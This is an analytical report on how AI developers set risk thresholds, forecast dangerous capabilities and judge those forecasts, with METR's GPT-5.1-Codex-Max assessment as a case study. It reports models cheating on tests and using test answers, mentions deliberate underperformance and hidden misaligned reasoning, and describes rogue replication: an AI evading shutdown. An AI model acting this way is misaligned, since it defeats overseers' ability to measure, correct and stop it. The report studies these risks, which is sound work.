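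### How much room should there be for error?

Raman and colleagues want developers to set conservative thresholds to account for uncertainty. If expert-level skill in weapons work would be dangerous, they suggest a threshold about halfway to that level, especially for models that anyone can download. They also think developers should disregard safeguards when applying some thresholds, since users can often get around them with cleverly worded requests or remove them with further training.

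For studies that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, Raman and colleagues propose that developers test whether either the average effect or the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold. In a hypothetical example, novices who use the model complete 8 percentage points more of the task than novices who do not, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 18 points. If the threshold is 15 points, the model passes the first test but fails the second. With four times as many participants and the same average, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 13 points and the model would pass both. The second, stricter test gives developers a reason to run larger studies, which Raman and colleagues recommend when the interval overlaps the threshold. However, it covers only the model in the study and does not account for uncertainty about its successor.

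Most of the thresholds they recommend are stated in words, not numbers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to a malicious user than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. Elsewhere they use the placeholders *x*% and *y*% instead of numbers. They do not want every measurable increase in danger to count as intolerable, because that would discourage developers from running sensitive tests.

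Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to including a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Code is voluntary, and the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

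The Code contains no figure for acceptable harm. Signatories choose and justify their own criteria. In most cases they must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express these in words such as "moderate" or "critical". They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

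Signatories choosing the margin have to consider that the model may become more capable after the tests, the safeguards may fail, and the assessment itself may be wrong. On the last point, the Code mentions weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose earlier assessments were too optimistic should therefore keep a wider margin. But the Code has no formula or minimum for the margin, so two companies with the same record could choose very different margins.

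### When will the next tier arrive?

Signatories also have to forecast capabilities. For each risk that has tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. After releasing a model, they must use their best efforts to collect information that would improve the estimates. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies' safety frameworks, based mainly on the Code, with a section for these forecasts.

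If a company gives only a range of dates, such as "in 9 to 18 months", without saying how confident it is, nobody can later check whether its forecasts had the right coverage. The range also doesn't show the chance that the model crosses the tier in the next three months, which is needed to support a claim that the next release will still lack the capability. A probability distribution would include that figure, but signatories don't have to give one.

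The forecasts can affect what a company is allowed to do. If a signatory can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures to keep the risk acceptable before it proceeds. Its model report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. These provisions suit inability claims, which stop being true as models improve. However, the Code does not define "reasonably foreseeable" as a probability, so a company that estimates a 1 in 40 chance that its model will cross a tier before the next assessment could argue that it must act or that it need not.

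### Limits on harm and limits on test scores

The Future of Life Institute also compared the safety frameworks that developers had published by September 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly defined their thresholds by describing capabilities in words. Meta, for instance, planned to stop development if a model could uniquely enable at least one complete catastrophic scenario, and to withhold a model that gave significant help with such a scenario but did not uniquely enable it. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the main exceptions were their highest thresholds for automated AI research, which were partly quantitative. The Institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

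Elon Musk's company xAI published numerical thresholds. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. These thresholds are limits on test scores rather than risk tolerances, although they are expressed as rates.

| Example | What it limits | What a tester has to do |
|---|---|---|
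| Campos and colleagues: at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables damage to critical infrastructure | Harm | Estimate how attackers, defenders and the model would affect one another |
| Raman and colleagues: not substantially more useful than existing sources for weapons work | Capability | Compare people working with and without the model |
| xAI: answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Test score | Count the answers |

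A limit on a test score is easy to check. By the earlier formula for a clean record, about 60 refusals in a row would show with 95% confidence that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 such questions. But the result is only weak evidence about harm. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 versions would have a better than even chance of getting at least one. To estimate the probability of harm from the score, xAI would also need to know how many people would try, how much the answers would add to what they could find elsewhere, and how many of those people could carry out an attack. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not connected its thresholds to any specific threat scenario.

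The biology and chemistry threshold also does not support an inability claim, because a model able to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen could still pass by refusing 96% of the questions. The score would then measure how well the safeguards work ($s$ in the formula above) rather than the model's capability ($c$).

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still mostly used capability thresholds to decide whether a risk was acceptable. They argue that these thresholds show harm is possible but often don't account for what makes it likely, such as who the attackers are. When a model crosses a threshold, some developers stop the release, while others add a set of safeguards and continue. Many leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code calls for. Developers also haven't settled how to combine several risks into one decision, or whether a single unacceptable risk should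 make the whole model unacceptable.

Researchers have begun to estimate harm directly. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that divides an attack into steps, estimates how likely each step is without AI, and uses test scores to judge how much a model changes those estimates. The method has been applied to nine kinds of cyber risk. Campos and colleagues need this sort of calculation for $R(c)$, but it still relies on expert judgment for rare and severe events with little historical data. Ziosi and colleagues warn that reducing such an estimate to a single score can make it look more precise than it is.

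## How wide are forecasts of AI capability, and how often have they been right?

The EU's Code of Practice does not specify how accurate signatories' capability forecasts must be. For several years, researchers have published forecasts of when AI will reach particular capabilities, and enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts. The 95% intervals tend to be at least two years wide, yet models have reached some scores before the interval began.

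### From a release date to a test score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) would score highly on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench tests the engineering side of AI research.

Their method has two steps. The first uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. A lead of 100 Elo points means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line from release date *x* to Elo rating *z*, using only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored:

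$$z = a + bx$$

The second step turns the rating into a benchmark score *y* between 0 and 1. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve:

$$y=\sigma(c+dz),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-u)}$$

They fitted this curve to all the models they had scores for, because they expected rating and score to be related in the same way for frontier and non-frontier models.

Putting the first formula into the second gives $y=\sigma(c+ad+bd\,x)$, which is still an S-curve in the release date, so using Elo as an intermediate step doesn't change the shape of the forecast. It gives the forecaster more data for estimating the speed of progress, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while few have scores on any particular agent benchmark.

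To find when models will reach 90%, the forecaster solves for *x*. The answer is the growth still needed divided by the yearly growth rate. This makes the uncertainty lopsided, because a slowdown delays the date by more than an equal speedup brings it forward. Suppose models score 50% today and the quantity inside σ grows by 1.25 a year. It has to grow by ln 9, or about 2.2, so models reach 90% in 21 months. If growth is 50% faster, they get there in 14 months, which is 7 months sooner. If it is 50% slower, they take 42 months, which is 21 months longer.

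Pimpale and colleagues calculated their intervals with a *bootstrap*. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, refitted the curves to each, and measured the spread of the resulting dates. This kind of interval shows how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the data. It is closer to a confidence interval for the trend than to a prediction interval for the next model, so it is probably too narrow for an inability claim.

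They also made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low forecasts, they gave 17 models the same simple tools and at most 2 million tokens per task. For the high forecasts, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public tools. The central date for a score of 90% was January 2028 with low elicitation and about March 2026 with high elicitation, a difference of 22 months. A developer making an inability claim should use the earlier date, since an attacker can use the better tools.

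### Errors on past data

Before choosing this method, Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods on models whose scores were already available. They took 38 models with scores on six older benchmarks, sorted them by release date into four groups, and fitted each method to the first group to predict the second. Then they fitted it to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

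| Intermediate measure | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combined score, which summarises a model's results across many benchmarks in a single number, gave the best forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo instead because too few frontier models had the benchmark results needed to calculate a combined score.

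If errors of 9.5 points follow a bell curve centred on zero, a 95% range extends about 19 points on either side of the forecast. A forecast of 66% would then have a range of 47% to 85%. Much of this error probably comes from the second step, predicting benchmark scores from Elo ratings. When Pimpale and colleagues used models' actual Elo ratings, the typical error across all models was still 8 points.

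Some of the test periods were as short as two months. Pimpale and colleagues then forecast a year or more ahead, and they acknowledge that the tests provide little evidence about forecasts that far out.

### Two forecasts and their outcomes

Developers publish their models' test results in documents called system cards, so readers can check the forecasts for two of the three benchmarks.

| Forecast of February 2025, high elicitation | Central forecast | 95% interval | Result |
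|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| Cybench reaches 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 93% in February 2026, on 37 of 40 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 | 87% | – | 80.9% |
| Cybench score in January 2026 | 66% | – | 79%, on 37 of 40 tasks |

The forecast date for SWE-bench Verified was almost exactly right, as Anthropic announced a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview a month after the central forecast. But the path to that score was very different from the one forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared six leading models, and the best was still Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, at 80.9%. Opus 4.6 had just scored 80.8%. Two months later the best score rose by 13 points, although an observer in February could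 have concluded that progress had stalled, perhaps because the remaining problems were faulty.

Models passed the Cybench mark much sooner than forecast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model solved 93% of the tasks on the first attempt, averaged over repeated trials. The result came ten months before the forecast's central date and two months before its interval began. If the interval left equal chances on both sides, Pimpale and colleagues had in effect given a date before it began a probability of about 1 in 40.

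Opus 4.6's score of 93% covers only 37 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, because Anthropic left out three. That is equivalent to solving about 34.4 tasks. On the full benchmark, the model would score 86% if it failed all three missing tasks and 93.5% if it solved them all. To reach 90%, it would need to solve them slightly more than half the time. Anthropic gave infrastructure and lack of time as its reasons, not difficulty, so the model probably did pass the 90% mark, though the February result doesn't prove it.

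The January figures avoid this problem. Opus 4.5 scored 79% on the same 37 tasks, so its score on all 40 would have been at least 73%, well above the forecast of 66%. In the same month the SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high. Errors of this size were typical in the earlier tests. These two were in opposite directions, so a developer could not have corrected both forecasts with one adjustment. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that far less effort had gone into getting good results from models on Cybench than on SWE-bench, which may explain why their data understated models' hacking ability and the forecast for it was too low.

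The RE-Bench forecast shows how wide an interval can become when data are scarce. Its estimate for when models would match human experts was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of nearly eight years is very likely to include the right date, but it is too wide to help a developer much in planning safeguards.

### Combining many benchmarks

One way to reduce the quirks of single benchmarks is to combine them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model *m* has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

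$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, because other models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extrapolated this trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A modest uncertainty in the yearly rate becomes a more than tenfold range in task length because the time horizon grows exponentially with capability.

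Ho and colleagues also asked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024. The extrapolation was slightly too low over the following year, probably because developers then introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose the date as the worst moment to forecast, so the small error is mildly reassuring.

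When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A forecast made then using the old rate would have been 0.34 units too low a year later. By their conversion, the actual time horizon would have been about 3.5 times longer than forecast.

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly such a break could be detected. Under moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. The real acceleration in 2024 was 1.95-fold, just under their twofold threshold for an alarm.

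### What people expected

Human forecasters' record on AI benchmarks is not obviously better than that of trend extrapolation, although they can in principle account for things trend lines leave out, such as a new training method they have heard about.

In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and forecasters expected roughly 50% in 2025. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022. Two of the four results due that year fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, both because models had improved faster than expected. Progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation.

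The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. The median forecast for when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list the tendency of capabilities to arrive earlier than experts expect among the factors that make every AI risk worse, because safety measures then come too late.

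These contests may exaggerate the bias, because organisers tend to pick benchmarks that researchers are working hard to beat. Developers have better information than outside forecasters, but they have been surprised too. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of hacking abilities that the company had expected to appear later.

The same system card includes a small expert forecast about a capability threshold. Anthropic requires extra safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do so already. Anthropic followed up with the last five,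 and each had either used an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, although it called the case for this more tenuous than for any earlier model. The follow-up questions were reasonable, since some of the five respondents had given inconsistent answers. But according to the system card, Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested danger. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have caught it. The survey also didn't produce a probability that anyone could later score.

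### Warnings during training

All the forecasts so far concern models that developers had not yet trained or released. A developer could also watch a model during training for signs that an ability is about to appear.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this idea on very small models. The paper is a single-author preprint whose experiments ran on one consumer graphics card, so its results provide little direct evidence about frontier systems. It is still unusual in scoring its forecasts properly, with stated intervals and with models that could never acquire the ability.

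The ability in question is continuing a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". To do this, a model first develops a component that attends to the previous token, and this component can serve as a warning sign. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. The ability appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training, and the warning sign appeared 975 steps earlier in the median run, or about 15% of training.

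A simpler warning based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well. But it typically came only 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already emerging. A signal can therefore correlate highly with the outcome without giving useful notice.

Howe set the width of the intervals with a method called *split conformal prediction*, which needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. The forecaster makes predictions for a set of calibration runs, sees how large the errors are, and makes the interval wide enough to cover most of them. Howe used 15 calibration runs. If a new run is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 16, so there is at most a 1 in 16 chance that it exceeds the other 15. An interval based on the largest of *n* calibration errors therefore has coverage of at least

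$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is about 94% for 15 runs. A forecaster who wanted this guarantee at 99% would need 99 runs.

Howe's 90% intervals did well:

| Test | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| Same setup, new random starting points | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the training text | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 |

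For the last three tests, Howe fixed the rule before training the models and recorded it in a public repository, though not with an independent registry. The rule needed revising because halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the warning sign and the ability. A fixed forecast of "975 steps later" would have failed. The revised rule predicts that the ability will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the warning sign appeared.

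Howe then tried to trigger false alarms. He designed a "trap" language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models that had no way to learn the repetition ability. The simple alarm went off in all ten. When he also required a slight improvement in the model's behaviour at the same moment, all the false alarms disappeared.

False alarms would waste a developer's time and money. An inability claim is more vulnerable to missed warnings, where the ability arrives before any alarm. The alarm came before the ability in all 50 cases across the 30 original runs and the first two blind tests. By the rule of three, the rate of missed warnings is therefore below about 6% with 95% confidence, for this one ability in toy models of this kind.

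Developers lack several things they would need to use the method on a frontier model. Researchers already knew which component comes before the repetition ability, but nobody has identified such a component for an ability like planning a cyberattack. Developers also train each frontier model only once, so they have no set of near-identical runs for calibration. Howe argues that they could at least measure false alarms by training models that cannot acquire an ability. In another part of the study, which used 466 runs on simpler tasks, thresholds that worked in one domain failed in the other. A different signal that seemed to give very early warning also failed when he retested it on new runs.

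### Predicting the first success

Extrapolation works worst for tasks that no model has yet completed, because scores near the bottom of an S-curve barely rise as capability grows. If the quantity inside σ rises by 2 a year, a model that solves 1 task in 100 is 2.3 years away from solving half of them, and a model that solves 3 in 100 is 1.7 years away, so two lucky successes bring the forecast forward by nearly seven months. If the model solves none, the forecaster has no starting point and knows only that the model's true success rate is probably below 3%.

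Ho and colleagues ran into this problem with the hardest benchmarks in their collection. Few models had scored well on them, so most of the data lay on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this made their method overestimate these benchmarks' difficulty. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect the first successes too late.

Researchers have two main ways to predict a capability before ordinary tests detect it. One is to train weaker models further on the task and see when they begin to succeed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* used this method, and the amount of usable warning it gave varied by benchmark. The other is to have a model try the same task thousands of times to measure very low success rates. If successive models had success rates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, a forecaster could predict the next improvement long before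 an ordinary test showed any success.

Repeated sampling suits short tasks that a computer can grade, but it is far more expensive for an attack that takes a person 20 hours. Rare successes also predict frequent ones only if both come from the same skill. For example, a model that guesses a password by luck once in 10,000 attempts will not progress to guessing it every time. A new training method can also raise the success rate by several steps at once.

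Howe's method avoids the zero scores by tracking the model's internals instead of its results. He also examined published checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from three families of language models. In one family, OLMo-2, the warning sign was present after 1 billion tokens of training, when the ability was still absent. The ability first appeared in the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens. The warning sign came before the ability, as predicted, but the checkpoints were too far apart to test the predicted timing.

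### What the intervals leave out

A bootstrap resamples existing models, so no resample can include a training method that none of them used. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their curves to models whose progress came mainly from larger training runs. They warned that reasoning models, which had just appeared, might make progress faster than forecast.

Their intervals also assume a fixed computing budget. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each of their own runs at 50 messages or 2 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues later found models still improving at 50 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of its Cybench tasks on average with one attempt at each, and all of them with 30. Someone attacking a real system can often keep trying, so a forecast of first-attempt scores may give a later date than the one by which an attacker could succeed.

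Better elicitation can move a model across a threshold with no change to the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of AI software run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. With the company's standard tools, Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold at best, just short of the 8-hour level. With an experimental set of tools it reached 427-fold, well beyond the 40-hour level. Forecasters who plot only the results from standard tools will have an accurate trend for performance with those tools, but not for what the model can do with better ones.

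Benchmarks are another source of error. Some contain faulty tasks, which keep even a perfect model below 100% and can make progress seem to level off. Others have answers that models may have seen during training. SWE-bench, for example, draws its problems from public software projects. Anthropic argued that memorised answers do not explain Mythos Preview's improvement, according to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of part of that model's system card. Models also sometimes cheat. When Anthropic reviewed Sonnet 4.6's attempts at a forecasting exercise, it found that the model had used the test answers in the only two runs that passed.

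Two scores on the same benchmark may not measure the same thing. *Cybench*, another page of the same online summary, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 89% on a later selection of 35 tasks, whereas Anthropic had reported 79% on 37. Dropping two tasks could have raised the score to 84% at most, so the test setup or the choice of tasks must also have changed. The ten-point difference is about as large as the forecasting method's typical error. Developers also run many of these tests themselves. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic produced the Mythos Preview scores with its own testing software, and that nobody had independently verified the competitors' figures listed beside them.

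These errors can make forecasts too early or too late. Memorised answers and cheating inflate test scores, so forecasts based on those scores give dates that are too early, which is the safer mistake. New training methods, larger budgets and better tools make capabilities arrive sooner, so forecasts that overlook them give dates that are too late. A developer who widens an interval equally on both sides to allow for all these errors would add too little room on the early side.

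By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's cyber tests that the company could no longer use them to track progress and began building harder ones. A new test at first has scores from only a few models, most of them probably near zero, so forecasters have to start again from the least informative part of the curve.

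## What happened when a safety assessment rested on a capability forecast?

In November 2025 METR published an assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for programming. METR argued that the models OpenAI developed over the next six months would still lack two dangerous abilities if progress stayed on trend. Those six months have passed, so the forecast can now be compared with what happened.

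One of the abilities was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, which METR fears could cause or worsen a range of other dangers. The other was *rogue replication*, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people, keeps them, and evades attempts to shut it down. METR looked ahead because a model could do either inside a company before its release.

METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5 had covered only "incremental" successors, which METR defined as models that improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on its predecessor, o3. Restricting a claim to models that are not much better makes it nearly true by definition. METR acknowledged this circularity and switched to a fixed period of six months.

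### From a test score to a six-month bound

METR first measured the model's time horizon on 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was roughly on trend.

METR then looked for reasons why this figure might be too low. It had allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, and performance improved little after the first 5 million. The model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs, and METR had counted those 14 as failures. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. With both changes, the estimate was about 5 hours 15 minutes and the upper end of the interval was 17.4 hours. METR considered even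 that far from concerning.

METR made the forecast with a bootstrap, the resampling method that Pimpale and colleagues used for benchmark scores. Each resample of the data gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting value for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR extrapolated from that value at that rate. It moved the starting date back by 60 days in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

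With the 60-day shift, the forecast covers about seven months of growth. To grow from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes in that time, the time horizon would have to double every three months. If the true starting value were 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the measured interval, doubling a little faster than every six months would be enough. Much of the gap between the central estimate and the bound therefore reflects uncertainty about the current model rather than about future progress.

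As METR describes it, the procedure varies the growth rate and the starting value but not the scatter of individual models around the trend. The bound is therefore closer to the edge of a confidence interval for the trend than to the edge of a prediction interval for a new model. Unless the 60-day shift made up for the difference, a new model had more than a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding the bound, even if the trend held.

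METR thought most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and used 20 hours in the rest of its argument. With a 20-hour time horizon, a model would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. METR expected the 80% time horizon to be about a quarter as long.

### Why 20 hours seemed safe

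METR argued from experience that a 20-hour time horizon would not be enough to make a model dangerous, because AI agents do better on tidy programming tests than in messier settings. For example, models that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine. METR did not say what time horizon would be dangerous.

The argument about AI research relied partly on the time people spend checking code. If checking takes a fraction *r* of the time that writing the code would have taken, then even an AI that writes instantly can speed up the work by at most

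$$\frac{1}{r}$$

which is ten times if *r* is 10%, and five times if it is 20%. METR thought that checking, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10%, at least in some areas. A tenfold speedup would therefore require developers to leave most of the code unchecked, and METR did not expect the models to be reliable enough for that. This is a good reason to doubt a tenfold speedup under careful supervision. It is weaker against a company that decides to accept more errors.

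METR reasoned that rogue replication would require a model to carry out complex operations reliably while banks, fraud investigators and police tried to stop it. METR judged this very unlikely for a model that fails half of the 20-hour tasks it attempts under test conditions.

These arguments would be easier to assess if METR had named a dangerous level. METR's bound was 20 hours, but nobody can work out the safety margin without knowing whether danger would begin at 25 hours or 500.

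### What METR took on trust

METR relied on several statements from OpenAI and reports that it did not verify them independently. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI stated that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning there.

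Such statements can matter as much as the statistics. An undisclosed tool that doubled the model's time horizon would have raised the bound for April from 13 hours 25 minutes to nearly 27 hours, well over the 20-hour limit METR relied on. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind that limit. METR considered the limit justified in light of this information, which readers cannot check.

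OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and says it did not change any conclusions because of their review. The work was also hurried. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

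### Did OpenAI's models stay under the bound?

The forecast covered only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models were ahead on METR's measure in early 2026, so judging the forecast by them would make it look less accurate than it was.

| Model | Date METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | Above GPT-5.3-Codex, below Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February 2026 | About 6.5 hours |
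| GPT-5.4 | 10 April 2026 | About 5.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes, after a correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 May 2026 | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |

The dates come from the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but some of the OpenAI figures come from weaker sources. Aigazine, a news site, reported the value for GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently before METR's correction. tdko, a forum user who follows METR's results, noted that this model had scored below GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from an AI-generated article credited to Smith. According to that article, the estimate rises to about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. METR's analysis of 20 March confirms that no model then had a longer measured time horizon than Claude Opus 4.6.

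All three OpenAI models were therefore below 13 hours 25 minutes under METR's usual scoring, and two were below half that. But METR had changed its test suite in January 2026, so the forecast and the results are on different scales. The new suite has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take a person at least eight hours, compared with 14 before. According to METR, the change raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

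If the forecast had shifted by similar percentages, the equivalent bound on the new suite would be between 15 and 21 hours. The OpenAI models are even further below that bound, including GPT-5.4 when its cheating is counted as success. This conversion is rough because each model's score changed by a different amount.

METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits an S-curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated time horizon was too long. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. tdko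 gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon before the correction as 14.5 hours. Without adjusting for the change of suite, its time horizon would have been above the November bound before the correction and below it afterwards.

The bound thus seems to have held for the OpenAI models that METR measured. But it was also meant to cover unreleased OpenAI models, and no outsider has published measurements of those. METR had also not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 by 8 May. One successful forecast is weak evidence that a stated 97.5% probability is accurate, since a bound that holds only 70% of the time would also usually pass a single test. The three results are not three independent tests, because the same company built the models and METR measured them on largely the same tasks.

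### Did the trend hold?

METR's conclusion applied only if there was no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. It wrote that it could not rule out either, and gave no probability for them. The bound therefore does not give the overall chance that OpenAI would build a model beyond 13 hours 25 minutes. If *b* is the chance of a trend break and *e* the chance that a break takes a model past the bound, the overall chance is

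$$b\,e+(1-b)\times 0.025$$

assuming that the 97.5th percentile is accurate when the trend holds. If *b* is 10% and *e* is 50%, the total is about 7%, nearly three times the 2.5% that the percentile suggests. These values are invented, but a developer who wants a probability for the whole claim has to supply some values for them. A more cautious percentile would not help much, because trend breaks alone contribute 5%.

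Only OpenAI knows whether it made a breakthrough or greatly increased its computing power. Outsiders can look for signs of either in test results, but OpenAI's show no obvious upward jump. Under standard scoring, GPT-5.4 had a slightly shorter time horizon than GPT-5.3-Codex.

It is less clear what the trend was. When METR introduced the new suite, it published doubling times of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's central estimate, these rates lead to very different results for April 2026:

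| Doubling time | Five months of growth | With the 60-day shift |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.6 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 131 days | 6.0 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 89 days | 8.8 hours | 14 hours |

The "worst-case" figure of 13 hours 25 minutes was not extreme. If OpenAI had kept up with the fastest rate, 89 days, and had been 60 days ahead internally, a simple central extrapolation would exceed that figure without any break in trend. METR's bootstrap estimated growth from OpenAI's models over several years, and the 89-day rate was published only after the forecast.

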